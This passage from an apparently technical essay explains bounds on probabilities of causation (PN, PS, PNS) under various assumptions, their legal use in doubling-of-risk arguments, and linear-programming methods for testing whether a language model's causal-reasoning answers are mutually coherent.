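[P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y) = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

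Tian and Pearl attribute this to terminal patients avoiding the drug. In the trial, random assignment puts terminal patients in both arms, so most deaths there are unrelated to the drug. In the survey, all of them are non-users. This makes the non-users' death rate high and leaves only users who were in no danger from the disease, so the drug is the only remaining explanation for any death among users.

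It is easy to read the low death rate among users as evidence that the drug is safe. *Causal Inference in Statistics* separates this impression from its correction by writing the lower limit on PN as a sum:

[P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x) + [P(y|x') − P(y_x')] / P(x,y) = −13 + 14 = 1

The first term compares users with non-users, which makes the drug look strongly protective. The second corrects for non-users dying twice as often in the survey (28 per 1,000) as untreated patients do in the trial (14 per 1,000).

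PN doesn't measure how often the drug kills, so "the drug certainly killed him" doesn't imply "the drug is very dangerous". Only 2 users in 1,000 died. Confusing the two claims may be another reason people resist the conclusion. PS, the probability that the drug would have killed a non-user who survived, is between 0.002 and 0.031. PNS, the share of all patients who would die with the drug and survive without it, is between 0.002 and 0.016. A regulator might reasonably leave the drug on the market while a court orders the manufacturer to compensate Mr A's family.

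### One death more or fewer

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived these figures to show how useful the limits can be, and that the certainty holds "barring sample errors". The next table shows how much that qualification matters by changing only the number of deaths in the untreated arm of the trial.

| Deaths per 1,000 in the untreated arm | Deaths among the 2,000 if no one took the drug | Users who would have died without it | PN |
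|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26 | −2 | The studies are incompatible |
| 14 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| 14.5 | 29 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 2 | 0 to 1 |

With one more death per 1,000, two users would have died without the drug. They could be the same two who died with it, in which case the drug killed neither, or two others whom the drug saved, in which case it killed both of those who died. The data therefore no longer rule out any value of PN between 0 and 1.

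With one fewer death per 1,000, only 26 of the 2,000 would die if no one took the drug. But 28 non-users died, so no causal model fits both studies. A court would have to conclude that the studies sampled different populations, that being in the trial changed patients' care, or that one of the counts was off by chance.

The lower limit on PN equals 1 only if P(y_x') = P(x',y), which is the smallest value of P(y_x') compatible with the records. So whenever the formula shows with certainty that x was necessary for y, the two studies are only just consistent with each other. Mueller and Pearl's figures for men and women are also only just consistent.

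Real data would rarely be precise enough. If the true death rate is 14 per 1,000, the number of deaths in an untreated arm of 1,000 people will typically be off by three or four through chance. Tian and Pearl warn that dividing by P(x,y) can make an error in PN many times larger than the error that caused it. In the lawsuit, P(x,y) is 0.001, so an error of 0.001 in P(y_x') moves the lower limit by 1. In the example of the hundred people, where P(x,y) is 0.28, the same error moves it by less than 0.004.

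*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for calculating the required study sizes. A simpler calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose we want the lower limit on PN to have a margin of error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, and that the survey figures are exact. The untreated arm of the trial would then need about 1,200 people at the rates in the hundred-person example, and more than 5 million at the rates in the lawsuit.

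Cheng and colleagues also describe a problem when two of the expressions in a limit are equal. This happens with the upper limit on PNS in the running example, where P(y'_x') and P(x,y) + P(x',y') are both 0.58. In such cases the estimated limit doesn't follow the usual bell curve, and the standard method of resampling the data gives the wrong margin of error. Taking the smaller of two noisy estimates also tends to give a value that is too low.

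A language model's answers have no sampling error if the tester states all the figures, but they may contain rounding errors. If a model rounds 1.4% to 1% in the lawsuit, its answer implies that 20 of the 2,000 would die if no one took the drug. This contradicts the 28 deaths among non-users, but only because of rounding. It is safer to ask for numbers of people out of a large total, and to decide how much error to allow in those numbers before dividing.

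The lawsuit is also a good test of whether a model is reasoning or repeating a memorized answer, since the case's figures appear in a widely used textbook. If a tester changes the 14 deaths to 15 and asks again whether the drug killed Mr A, the correct answer changes from "certainly" to "these studies can't tell us".

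## Exact values under no confounding and no prevention

The records and the trial show only that between 57% and 100% of the 28 takers who recovered needed the medicine. Researchers and courts often want a single number. To get one, they usually assume that takers and non-takers don't differ in ways that matter for recovery, and that the medicine never prevents anyone from recovering.

### No confounding

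Exogeneity, or no confounding, means that P(y_x) = P(y|x) and P(y_x') = P(y|x'). It does not hold when the hundred people choose for themselves whether to take the medicine, but it does hold in a large randomized trial on the same population, where 64% recover with the medicine and 42% without it.

Exogeneity simplifies the limits on PN. The lower limit was [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y). If P(y_x') equals P(y|x'), the numerator becomes P(x)[P(y|x) − P(y|x')]. The denominator is P(x)P(y|x), so P(x) cancels. The other limits simplify in the same way:

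| Quantity | Lower limit (0 if negative) | Upper limit | In the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | P(y\|x) − P(y\|x') | the smaller of P(y\|x) and P(y'\|x') | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| PN | the lower limit on PNS, divided by P(y\|x) | the upper limit on PNS, divided by P(y\|x) | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| PS | the lower limit on PNS, divided by P(y'\|x') | the upper limit on PNS, divided by P(y'\|x') | 0.38 to 1 |

Here PN describes trial patients who got the medicine by chance and recovered, not people who chose it themselves.

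The limits on PN need only half of the no-confounding assumption. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that it is enough for treatment to be independent of the outcome people would have without it. The other half isn't needed because, by the consistency rule, the takers' recorded outcomes are their outcomes with the medicine.

A stronger form of exogeneity requires takers and non-takers to have the same mix of response types. Then, by the consistency rule, PN is the share of takers who are *helped*, divided by the share who recover. Since the share of takers who are *helped* is now the same as in the whole population:

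PN = PNS / P(y|x)

PS = PNS / P(y'|x')

In the trial, 30% of patients are *helped*, so PN is 0.30/0.64, or 0.47, and PS is 0.30/0.58, or 0.52. The stronger assumption leaves the limits unchanged, but revising PN or PS now requires revising the other.

The ordinary form of exogeneity doesn't imply these equations. Suppose 50 people take a medicine and 50 don't:

| | Always | Helped | Harmed | Never |
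|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takers | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Non-takers | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In both groups, 60% would recover with the medicine and 40% without it, so there is no confounding in the ordinary sense. PNS is 0.30, and the equation gives a PN of 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. But only 10 of the 30 takers who recover are *helped*, so the true PN is 0.33. Tian and Pearl point out that researchers can test ordinary exogeneity by comparing records with a trial, but can't test the joint form. People usually accept the joint form when they believe nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome, as when a coin flip assigns the treatment.

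### No prevention

Monotonicity means that bringing about x never turns y into not-y. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention" because their y is usually a disease and their x an exposure they assume never prevents it. For the medicine, where y is recovery, monotonicity means that the medicine harms no one.

If the *harmed* row of the table is empty, the people who would recover without the medicine are exactly the *always* people. Those who would recover with it are the *always* and *helped* people. Subtracting gives the share who are *helped*:

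PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

For PN, recall that if no one took the medicine, recoveries would fall from P(y) to P(y_x'), with all of the change among takers. If no taker starts to recover, everyone who makes up the fall is a *helped* taker. Dividing by the takers who recovered gives:

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)

For PS, imagine giving the medicine to everyone who now goes without it. The extra recoveries are all *helped* non-takers, so:

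PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y')

These are the lower limits that hold without assumptions, and under monotonicity they are the exact values. From the trial, the formula for PN uses only the untreated arm, and the formula for PS uses only the treated arm. With records alone, PN and PS could be anywhere between 0 and 1, even if the treatment harms no one, because confounding could account for any difference between takers and non-takers.

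The formulas give the wrong values for the hundred people, because 8 of them are *harmed*:

| Quantity | Monotonic formula | True value |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22 | 0.30 |
| PN | (0.58 − 0.42) / 0.28 = 0.571 | 0.643 |
| PS | (0.64 − 0.58) / 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

Without the medicine, the 18 *helped* takers would not recover, but the 2 *harmed* takers would. The formula uses the net loss of 16 recoveries as if it were the number *helped*. Similarly, the 6 extra recoveries in the formula for PS are 12 *helped* non-takers minus 6 *harmed* ones.

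The exact formulas also depend on the outcome having only two values. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) uses data on study time and exam scores for 649 students, with scores grouped into low, medium and high. Suppose that without extra study one student would score low and another medium, and that with it one would score medium and the other high. Each may have risen one level, or the low scorer may have risen two while the other stayed at medium. Neither student does worse in either case, so monotonicity allows both. Also assuming that no one rises by more than one level would rule out the second case.

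### Both assumptions together

If there is no confounding and no one is *harmed*, ordinary records are enough to determine all three quantities. With RR standing for the relative risk, P(y|x)/P(y|x'), the formula for PN becomes:

PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x) = 1 − 1/RR

Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio or, often, the "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl object to the second name because the ratio is purely statistical and measures attribution only when both assumptions hold. Under these assumptions, PNS equals the difference between the two rates, and PS equals that difference divided by P(y'|x'). The psychologist Patricia Cheng uses this last quantity as a measure of "causal power" in a theory of how people judge the strength of causes.

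The two assumptions together also imply the joint form of exogeneity. With no one *harmed*, the *always* people are those who would recover without the medicine, and exogeneity makes their share the same among takers and non-takers. The share who would recover with the medicine is also the same in both groups, so the shares of *helped* and *never* people are too.

What researchers can learn about PN therefore depends on their assumptions as well as their data:

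| Assumptions | Trial only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Interval |
| No prevention | Nothing | Nothing | Exact value |
| No confounding | Interval | Interval | Interval |
| Both | Exact value | Exact value | Exact value |

### When courts ask whether the risk doubled

In a lawsuit over a disease, the civil standard of "more likely than not" requires PN to exceed 0.5. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, reports that some courts accept a relative risk above 2 as enough evidence for a jury to consider. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must meet that threshold or can succeed with a lower relative risk.

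Suppose 10 in 1,000 unexposed people get a disease, compared with 25 in 1,000 exposed people, and there is no confounding. About 10 of the 1,000 exposed people would have fallen ill without the exposure. If all 10 are among the 25 who did fall ill, the other 15 fell ill because of the exposure, and PN is 15/25, or 0.6. If the exposure prevented the disease in some of the 10, more than 15 of the 25 fell ill because of it, and PN is higher. A relative risk above 2 therefore implies a PN above 0.5, whether or not the exposure protects anyone.

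Requiring a relative risk above 2 is harder to justify. If 15 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill instead of 25, the relative risk is 1.5 and PN is at least 0.33. But if the exposure prevented 5 of the 10 cases that would have occurred without it, it caused 10 of the 15 that did occur, and PN is 0.67. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a relative risk below 2 does not imply a probability of causation below 50%. A court that rejects a claim because the relative risk is below 2 is assuming that the exposure prevented no cases, perhaps without realising it.

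Timing can also make the relative risk misleading. Green and colleagues note that an exposure may bring forward a disease that the person would have developed anyway. If y means "ever gets the disease", such a person counts as *always*, even though the exposure may have made the disease start ten years earlier. A question about PN should therefore specify a time, such as "Would she have had the disease by the age of 60?"

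Freedman and Stark (1999), in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, object to the rule because of bias, confounding and differences between individuals. (David Freedman is not the Freedman who co-wrote the judges' guide.) For example, a relative risk of about 1.5 could average a fivefold risk in a tenth of people and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. If the background risk is the same for all and the exposure protects no one, PN is 0.8 for an exposed patient in the small group, 0.09 for one in the large group, and 0.33 for one whose group is unknown.

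According to Tian and Pearl, Freedman and Stark imply that a court should consider only people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if we included every relevant characteristic, PN would be 0 or 1, because we would know whether the plaintiff would have fallen ill without the exposure. They think the "more probable than not" standard requires courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. That seems right about the legal standard, but it doesn't justify using the average of 0.33 if a blood test could show which group the plaintiff belongs to. Their reply also doesn't address the concern about bias and confounding, which could easily lead a study to estimate a relative risk above 2 when the true value is 1.8.

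A language model could correctly give all three values of PN in this example, because each is based on different information about the patient. A tester should therefore keep that information the same when comparing answers.

PN values for different causes of one illness needn't add up to 1. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking, 5 for asbestos, and 50 to 60 for both. If we use 50 for both and assume no confounding, removing smoking would cut the relative risk of someone with both exposures from 50 to 5, so PN for smoking is at least 0.9. Removing asbestos would cut it from 50 to 10, so PN for asbestos is at least 0.8. The sum exceeds 1 because many of these cancers would not have occurred without both exposures.

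### Correcting for confounding

If no one is harmed but there is confounding, PN is the excess risk ratio plus the correction [P(y|x') − P(y_x')] / P(x,y). In the lawsuit, this sum was −13 + 14 = 1.

For the hundred people, the excess risk ratio (0.20/0.70) and the correction (0.08/0.28) are both 0.286. They add up to 0.571, the value from the monotonic formula, so the records alone would give only half of it. The correction is positive because non-takers recover more often without the medicine than the whole population would (50% against 42%). Takers would recover less often without it than non-takers do, so comparing the two groups understates how many takers needed it.

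The correction depends only on how people would do without the medicine. In the example, the medicine also helps a larger share of takers than of non-takers. Tian and Pearl point out that this kind of association needs no separate correction. It affects how often takers recover, which is already recorded.

### Testing whether anyone is harmed

If the medicine harms no one, giving it to more people can't reduce the number who recover. No one takes it in the situation that P(y_x') describes, some people do in the records, and everyone does in the situation that P(y_x) describes. So monotonicity implies:

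P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x)

In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug would kill some of the men, and the men's figures fail this test because 70% survive when they choose for themselves but only 49% would if they all took the drug. The monotonic formula for PS would give (0.49 − 0.70)/0.09, or about −2.3, which can't be a probability. The women's figures pass because 39.9% survive when they choose for themselves, which is between the trial's 21% and 49%.

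The hundred people also pass the test, because 0.42 ≤ 0.58 ≤ 0.64, although 8 of them are *harmed*. The test compares only net changes, so it detects harm only if the *harmed* outnumber the *helped* among the takers or among the non-takers. Here the *helped* outnumber the *harmed* by 18 to 2 among the takers and by 12 to 6 among the non-takers.

No better test is possible with these figures. The following population has no *harmed* people, but its records and trial results would be identical:

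| | Always | Helped | Harmed | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takers | 12 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Non-takers | 30 | 6 | 0 | 24 |

Tian and Pearl prove that whenever the figures pass the test and P(y_x) and P(y_x') fall within their assumption-free limits, some model in which no one is harmed fits the figures.

A test can fail because the treatment harms someone or because the trial and the records describe different populations. If harm is biologically impossible, the second explanation is likelier. Hashimoto and colleagues advise researchers to withdraw or revise an assumption that conflicts with the data.

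### Asking about the assumption first

Suppose a language model gives the correct observational and interventional answers for the hundred people and puts PN at 0.64. The monotonic formula gives 0.571, but the model's answers are still consistent, because they don't include the claim that the medicine harms no one. They imply that about 2 of the 40 takers are harmed, so the PN answer would contradict that claim if it were among the earlier answers.

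A tester should therefore ask about harm before asking for PN. "Is the medicine harmless?" is a poor question, because a model might reasonably answer no on account of nausea. It is better to ask, "Out of 100 people like these, how many would recover without the medicine but stay ill with it?" A number also distinguishes "none" from "hardly any", and it gives an exact check that doesn't assume monotonicity:

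PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x') + the share who are *harmed*

In the example, 0.30 = 0.22 + 0.08. If a model gives only a maximum for the share of people who are harmed, the tester can still use that maximum. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "ε-limited harm", where ε is the maximum. If at most 10 people in 100 are harmed, PNS must be between 0.22 and 0.32, and PN between 16/28 and 26/28.

The assumption of exogeneity (no confounding) must also be stated before it can be used to check coherence. If a model gives 70% for people who took the medicine and 64% for the whole population if everyone took it, the two figures are contradictory only if its answers also include the claim that there is no confounding, or if the question states that a coin flip decided who took the medicine.

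The table assumes that the model has given the correct observational and interventional answers for the hundred people.

| What the model has already said | Its next answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about harm | PN is 0.64 | Coherent |
| No one is *harmed* | PN is 0.64 | Contradiction: PN must be 0.571 |
| No one is *harmed* | PN is 0.571 | Coherent, but wrong in the example |
| 5 in 100 are *harmed* | PNS is 0.30 | Contradiction: PNS must be 0.27 |
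| Nothing about harm | PN is 0.50 | Contradiction: PN is at least 0.571 whether or not anyone is *harmed* |

If recovery depends partly on luck, a medicine that lowers no one's chances of recovery can still leave some people *harmed*. The question about 100 people should therefore include an instruction to count anyone who would stay ill with the medicine through bad luck.

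## Testing a whole set of answers at once

Answers can pass separate checks and still contradict one another. Suppose a language model gives the correct observational and interventional answers for the hundred people, then puts PN at 0.80, PS at 0.30 and PNS at 0.40. Each value is within its limits (0.571 to 1 for PN, 0.20 to 1 for PS, 0.22 to 0.58 for PNS). But by Tian and Pearl's lemma, those values of PN and PS require PNS to be 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.314, rather than the model's 0.40.

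If PS is 0.30, then 9 of the 30 non-takers who stayed ill are *helped*. A PNS of 0.40 requires 31 more *helped* people among the takers who recovered, but only 28 takers recovered. So PS and PNS contradict each other whatever PN is.

Checking every pair of answers would catch that mistake but miss others. If PS were 0.50 instead of 0.30, any two of the three answers would be coherent with each other, but PN and PS together would imply a PNS of 0.374 rather than 0.40.

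Anyone who remembers the lemma can find these errors by hand. For a longer list of answers, it is safer to check directly whether any single causal model gives all of them.

### Turning answers into equations

The unknowns are the eight cells of the table of the hundred people, now written as shares of the population:

| Response type | Takers | Non-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Always | a | e |
| Helped | b | f |
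| Harmed | c | g |
| Never | d | h |

Each answer becomes an equation in these unknowns:

| Answer | Equation |
|---|---|
| P(x,y) = 0.28 | a + b = 0.28 |
| P(x,y') = 0.12 | c + d = 0.12 |
| P(x',y) = 0.30 | e + g = 0.30 |
| P(x',y') = 0.30 | f + h = 0.30 |
| P(y_x) = 0.64 | a + b + e + f = 0.64 |
| P(y_x') = 0.42 | a + c + e + g = 0.42 |
| PN = 0.80 | b = 0.80(a + b) |
| PS = 0.30 | f = 0.30(f + h) |
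| PNS = 0.40 | b + f = 0.40 |

The cells must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities like these, usually while making some quantity as large or as small as possible. Tian and Pearl used one to find the limits on PN, PS and PNS. To test coherence, we add all the answers to the program as constraints and check only whether a solution exists.

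A conditional answer can be written as a linear equation because the tester already knows its value. "PN is 0.80" is a claim about a ratio, b/(a + b), but multiplying both sides by a + b gives the linear equation b = 0.80(a + b). The same method works for questions that have no formula in the literature on bounds. One example is the share of all recovered people who would have stayed ill without the medicine, which Ibeling and Icard call the probability of disablement. The true value is 18 in 58, or 0.31, so the equation is b = 0.31(a + b + e + g).

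Once multiplied out, the equation for PN holds for any number the model gave if a and b are both zero, even though PN is then undefined. The tester should therefore check that the program has a solution in which the group PN describes isn't empty. If there are several groups to check, finding one solution for each is enough, because the average of those solutions also satisfies every equation and leaves none of the groups empty.

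The tester can add inequalities such as "at most 5 in 100 are harmed" directly to the program. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) discusses claims joined by "and", "or" and "not". If a model answers that either no one is *harmed* or PN is below 0.60, the tester can run one program for each possibility, and the answers are coherent if at least one program has a solution.

Claims of independence are harder to test. "There is no confounding" is linear if we know that 40% of people take the medicine, because the condition for P(y_x) becomes a + b = 0.40(a + b + e + f). If that share isn't given, the condition multiplies unknowns together, and a linear program can't handle it. The axioms in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) cover claims with such products, so we can still use them to derive a contradiction when no model fits.

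### Why the test is complete

For one cause and one effect, the answers are coherent if and only if the program has a solution.

Suppose first that some structural causal model gives all the answers. We can sort its background conditions into eight groups by whether the person takes the medicine and by their response type. The total probabilities of these groups then satisfy every equation.

If the program has a solution, the eight numbers fill the table. A filled table is a structural causal model, as it was for the hundred people, and this model gives all the answers.

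Tian and Pearl derive the eight unknowns differently. X, Y, Y_x and Y_x' each have two values, giving sixteen combinations. The consistency rule excludes half of them, such as the one in which a person takes the medicine and would recover with it but stays ill. The remaining eight are the unknowns, so every solution of the program satisfies the rule.

If none of the questions is counterfactual, checking the limits that the records put on P(y_x) and P(y_x') can replace running the program. Ibeling and Icard show that observational and interventional probabilities for X and Y come from some causal model exactly when they stay within those limits and setting X to a value always gives X that value.

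Observational answers alone need no causal check, because some causal model fits any ordinary probability distribution over X and Y.

### Finding the answers that conflict

Suppose the language model gives the correct observational and interventional answers but puts PN at 0.50. Half of the 28 takers who recovered would then have recovered anyway, so a = 0.14. We can combine three of the equations:

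| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Start with P(y_x') | a + c + e + g = 0.42 |
| Subtract P(x',y) | a + c = 0.12 |
| Subtract a = 0.14 | c = −0.02 |

Takers whom the medicine harms would have to make up −2% of the population, so no causal model gives these answers.

There is always a proof of this kind. According to a theorem known as Farkas' lemma, if a list of linear equations has no non-negative solution, some weighted sum of them has no negative coefficient on the left and a negative number on the right. Common solvers can report the weights. If we keep the symbols instead of the numbers, the same steps give the general rule that the answers broke:

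P(y_x') − P(x',y) − (1 − PN)P(x,y) ≥ 0

This rearranges to the lower limit on PN. Tian and Pearl found their limits with a program by Alexander Balke that works through the possible sets of weights and prints the resulting formulas.

The weights also show which answers matter to the conflict. Here it involves PN, P(y_x'), P(x',y) and P(x,y). Any of these changes would make the answers coherent:

| Answer to change | Given | Nearest coherent value |
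|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.50 | 0.571 |
| P(y_x') | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| P(x',y), moving people to P(x',y') | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| P(x,y), moving people to P(x,y') | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Changing P(y_x) would not make the answers coherent, because its equation has a weight of zero. But the solver can't determine which of the four answers is wrong. If the question supplied the records, the mistake must be in PN or P(y_x').

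### How far the answers are from coherent

If PN must be at least 0.571, a language model that answers 0.57 has made a smaller mistake than one that answers 0.10. One way to measure the size of the mistake is the distance to coherence, the smallest δ such that changing each answer by at most δ can make the whole set coherent.

In the last example, suppose the records stay fixed because they were part of the question. PN can rise by δ and so can P(y_x'), so we need:

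(0.50 − δ) × 0.28 + 0.30 ≤ 0.42 + δ

The smallest solution is δ = 0.016, which raises PN to 0.516 and P(y_x') to 0.436. The answers at the start of this section (PN = 0.80, PS = 0.30 and PNS = 0.40) are more than three times as far from coherent, at a distance of 0.054, even though each is within its own limits and the original PN of 0.50 is not.

With conditional answers, δ multiplies some of the unknowns, so a single linear program can't find it. But the problem is linear for any fixed δ, so the tester can try a value, check whether a solution exists, and keep halving the range until δ is precise enough.

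A tester can also minimize the sum of the changes instead of the largest change. In the example, the smallest sum comes from changing only P(y_x'), by 0.02. Minimizing the sum makes more sense if the tester suspects one bad answer among many good ones, while minimizing the largest change suits answers that are all slightly imprecise.

Rounding is a common reason for imprecision. A figure that someone has rounded to a whole percentage can be off by up to 0.005, so rounding can't explain a distance of 0.016. If the model gives only multiples of 5%, each figure can be off by 0.025, which could explain 0.016 but not 0.054. When the amount of rounding is known, one program is enough. An answer of 0.42 becomes a range from 0.415 to 0.425, and a PN of 0.50 becomes:

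0.495(a + b) ≤ b ≤ 0.505(a + b)

The same tolerance won't suit every question. In the variant of the lawsuit with 13 deaths per 1,000 in the untreated arm of the trial, no causal model fits both studies. But the trial implies a P(y_x') of 0.013 and the survey requires at least 0.014, so the gap is only 0.001, and a tolerance of 0.005 would hide the contradiction. For rare outcomes, the tester should set the tolerance in proportion to the answers.

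Answers can also vary when a tester repeats the same question. The tester could average them, but the average of several coherent sets of answers may not be coherent. Suppose that in one run 10 people in 100 take the medicine and recover, and all of them would have stayed ill without it. In another run 50 in 100 take it and recover, and all of them would have recovered anyway. In both runs, everyone else goes without the medicine and would stay ill even with it.

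| | P(x,y) | PN | P(x',y') | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Another run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both runs are coherent, but their averages contradict each other. The lemma gives a PNS of 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15, while the average PNS is 0.05. This happens because PN is a share of a different group in each run. Shares of the whole population can be averaged without this problem, so it is better to first convert PN into the share of the whole population that took the medicine, recovered and needed it to recover. That share averages 0.05, the same as PNS.

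### More than two treatments or outcomes

If X and Y have more than two values each, the test works the same way but needs more unknowns. With three doses of a medicine and three possible outcomes, a response type lists one outcome for each dose, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 types. Each person also takes one of the three doses, which makes 27 × 3 = 81 cells. If X and Y have n values each, the program has nⁿ·n unknowns.

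Shu and Li found a much smaller program for questions of one kind: what share of people would have outcome y₁ under treatment x₁, y₂ under x₂, and so on up to yₖ under xₖ? PNS is the simplest example. For such a question, it is enough to know which of the k treatments would give each person the outcome named for it, and which treatment the person actually has. This takes 2ᵏ·n unknowns. If the question names an outcome for every treatment, the sizes are:

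| Values of X and of Y | Full program | Smaller program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 81 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 160 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 10,240 |

Shu and Li also proved that formulas give the exact limits without any program. For each treatment j that the question names, let αⱼ be the share of people who would have the named outcome if everyone had that treatment, βⱼ the share who have both the treatment and that outcome in the records, and cⱼ the share who have the treatment. The lower limit is the largest of:

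- 0
- the sum of all the αⱼ, minus (k − 1)
- for any one treatment i, βᵢ plus the sum of (αⱼ + cⱼ − βⱼ) over the other named treatments, minus (k − 1)

The upper limit is the smallest of:

- the sum of all the βⱼ, plus the share of people on treatments that the question doesn't name
- the smallest αⱼ
- for any group of two or more named treatments, the sum of their (αⱼ − βⱼ), divided by one less than the number of treatments in the group

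Shu and colleagues illustrate the formulas with an invented example. A company has three new drinks and wants to know what share of customers would buy the peach one, ignore the melon one, and put the durian one in their basket without paying. In an experiment that assigns each customer one drink, 77% buy the peach drink, 90% ignore the melon drink, and about 74% put the durian drink in their basket. In a survey, 900 customers choose a drink for themselves.

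For the upper limit, we count the customers whose recorded behaviour fits the pattern. One chose peach and bought it, 45 chose melon and did nothing, and 483 chose durian and put it in their basket. Nobody else can fit the pattern, so the share is at most 529 out of 900, or 0.588.

For the lower limit, we start with those 483 durian customers and remove as many as possible. According to the experiment, 23% of customers, or 207 of the 900, wouldn't buy the peach drink. In the survey, 199 of them chose peach, which leaves 8. Similarly, 90 customers wouldn't ignore the melon drink, and 73 of them chose melon, which leaves 17. Even if all 25 are among the durian customers, 458 still fit the pattern, so the share is at least 0.509. An earlier method gave a lower limit of 0.428, which is too low to show that most customers fit the pattern.

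Shu and Li extend the formulas to questions that also state a known fact, such as which treatment the person had and what happened. But the formulas check only one counterfactual answer at a time against the records and the trial. Several counterfactual answers from a language model can each be within their limits and still conflict with one another, like the PN, PS and PNS at the start of this section. Testing them together generally requires the full program.

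With ten values, the full program is too large to write out. However, *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) proves that if any model fits a list of claims, so does a model with no more kinds of people than there are claims. Finding which kinds to include is still hard.

### More variables

*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) extends the program to any number of variables. Each kind of person now has a rule for every variable, which gives the variable's value for each combination of values of the variables before it. Composition and effectiveness, the two general laws of counterfactuals, then hold automatically. The variables must have an order in which causes come before effects, so the method excludes models in which X and Y affect each other.

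One of Rossetto and Antonucci's examples uses records of applications to the University of California, Berkeley, which list each applicant's gender, which of six departments they applied to, and whether they were admitted. They ask how the admission rate would change if applicants were women rather than men but still applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. There are 294,912 kinds of applicant, because each has one of two genders, a department they would choose as a man, a department they would choose as a woman, and an admission decision for each of the twelve combinations of gender and department. Rossetto and Antonucci group applicants who have the same recorded values and make the same contribution to the answer, which leaves 60 unknowns.

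The change in the admission rate could be anything from −0.691 to 0.688, a wide range but still much tighter than bounding the parts separately would give. The rate for applicants treated as women is a sum of six terms, one for each department, and the separate upper limits on these terms add up to 2.63. Subtracting the lowest possible rate for men, 0.312, gives an upper limit of 2.32 on the change, although a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Each limit is correct, but no single model can reach all of them.

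### Causal graphs as further constraints

The Berkeley range shrinks to a single value, 0.043, under a set of causal assumptions that Rossetto and Antonucci call the standard fairness model. People usually express such assumptions as a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The graph constrains the answers mainly through its missing arrows, because each one excludes some models. A set of answers that is coherent on its own may therefore contradict a graph.

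Shu, Lei and Li (2027), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, give an invented example of a drug to prevent diabetes. They ask what share of people would stay free of diabetes if they took it regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. If everyone took the drug regularly, 63% would stay free of diabetes. If everyone took it occasionally, 55% would develop prediabetes, and if no one took it, 56% would develop diabetes. Without a graph, the share of people with all three responses could be anything from 0% to 55.1%.

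If family history is the only thing that affects both how often people take the drug and whether they develop diabetes, the share of people with all three responses can be at most 0.033. This is because, in each of the three family-history groups, one of the responses has a rate of only 1 in 30. If a language model put the share at 0.30, its answer would be coherent with the overall figures but would contradict the graph and the figures for each group. Before using this check, a tester should ask whether anything besides family history affects both drug use and diabetes, or state in the question that nothing does.

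Partial knowledge of the graph can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) adds covariates to the program, which are characteristics that the treatment doesn't affect, such as age. The program can use figures by age and figures by sex even if nobody has figures for each combination of the two. In simulations with 1,000 random populations, one covariate narrowed the average range for PNS from 0.214 to 0.162. With six covariates, the best one alone gave most of the benefit, narrowing the average range from 0.397 to 0.325, while using all six narrowed it to 0.317.

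*Self-Compatibility* (2023) applies a similar test to causal graphs, to evaluate methods that infer graphs from data when the true graph is unknown. The test takes a graph for each of several sets of variables and checks whether one causal model could produce all the interventional probabilities that the graphs imply. A tester could do the same with graphs that a language model draws for overlapping sets of variables.

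Covariates keep the program linear, but mediators, which are steps between the cause and the effect, may not. If a medicine works partly by lowering blood pressure, a graph may imply that two quantities are independent once we know the blood pressure, and this constraint multiplies unknowns by each other. In Xie and Li's simulations, adding a mediator to a covariate narrowed the average range for PNS only from 0.242 to 0.231. It also made the problem non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A solver can therefore show that the answers are coherent by finding a model that fits them, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are incoherent, because the solver may have missed it.

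## Experiments on language models

A solver can test only the numbers it receives, so a tester has to make sure they all describe the same people, treatment and outcome. Otherwise, the model's answers can differ without contradicting one another.

### How to ask

The safest approach is to begin every question with the same short description. For an invented medicine, it might read: "One thousand adults have the same infection. Each can take one tablet a day at home for a week. Some choose to take the tablets and some don't. Someone has recovered if they have no fever on day 14." The words "at home" and "on day 14" specify the version of the treatment and the time of the outcome.

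Each question should then name the people it counts:

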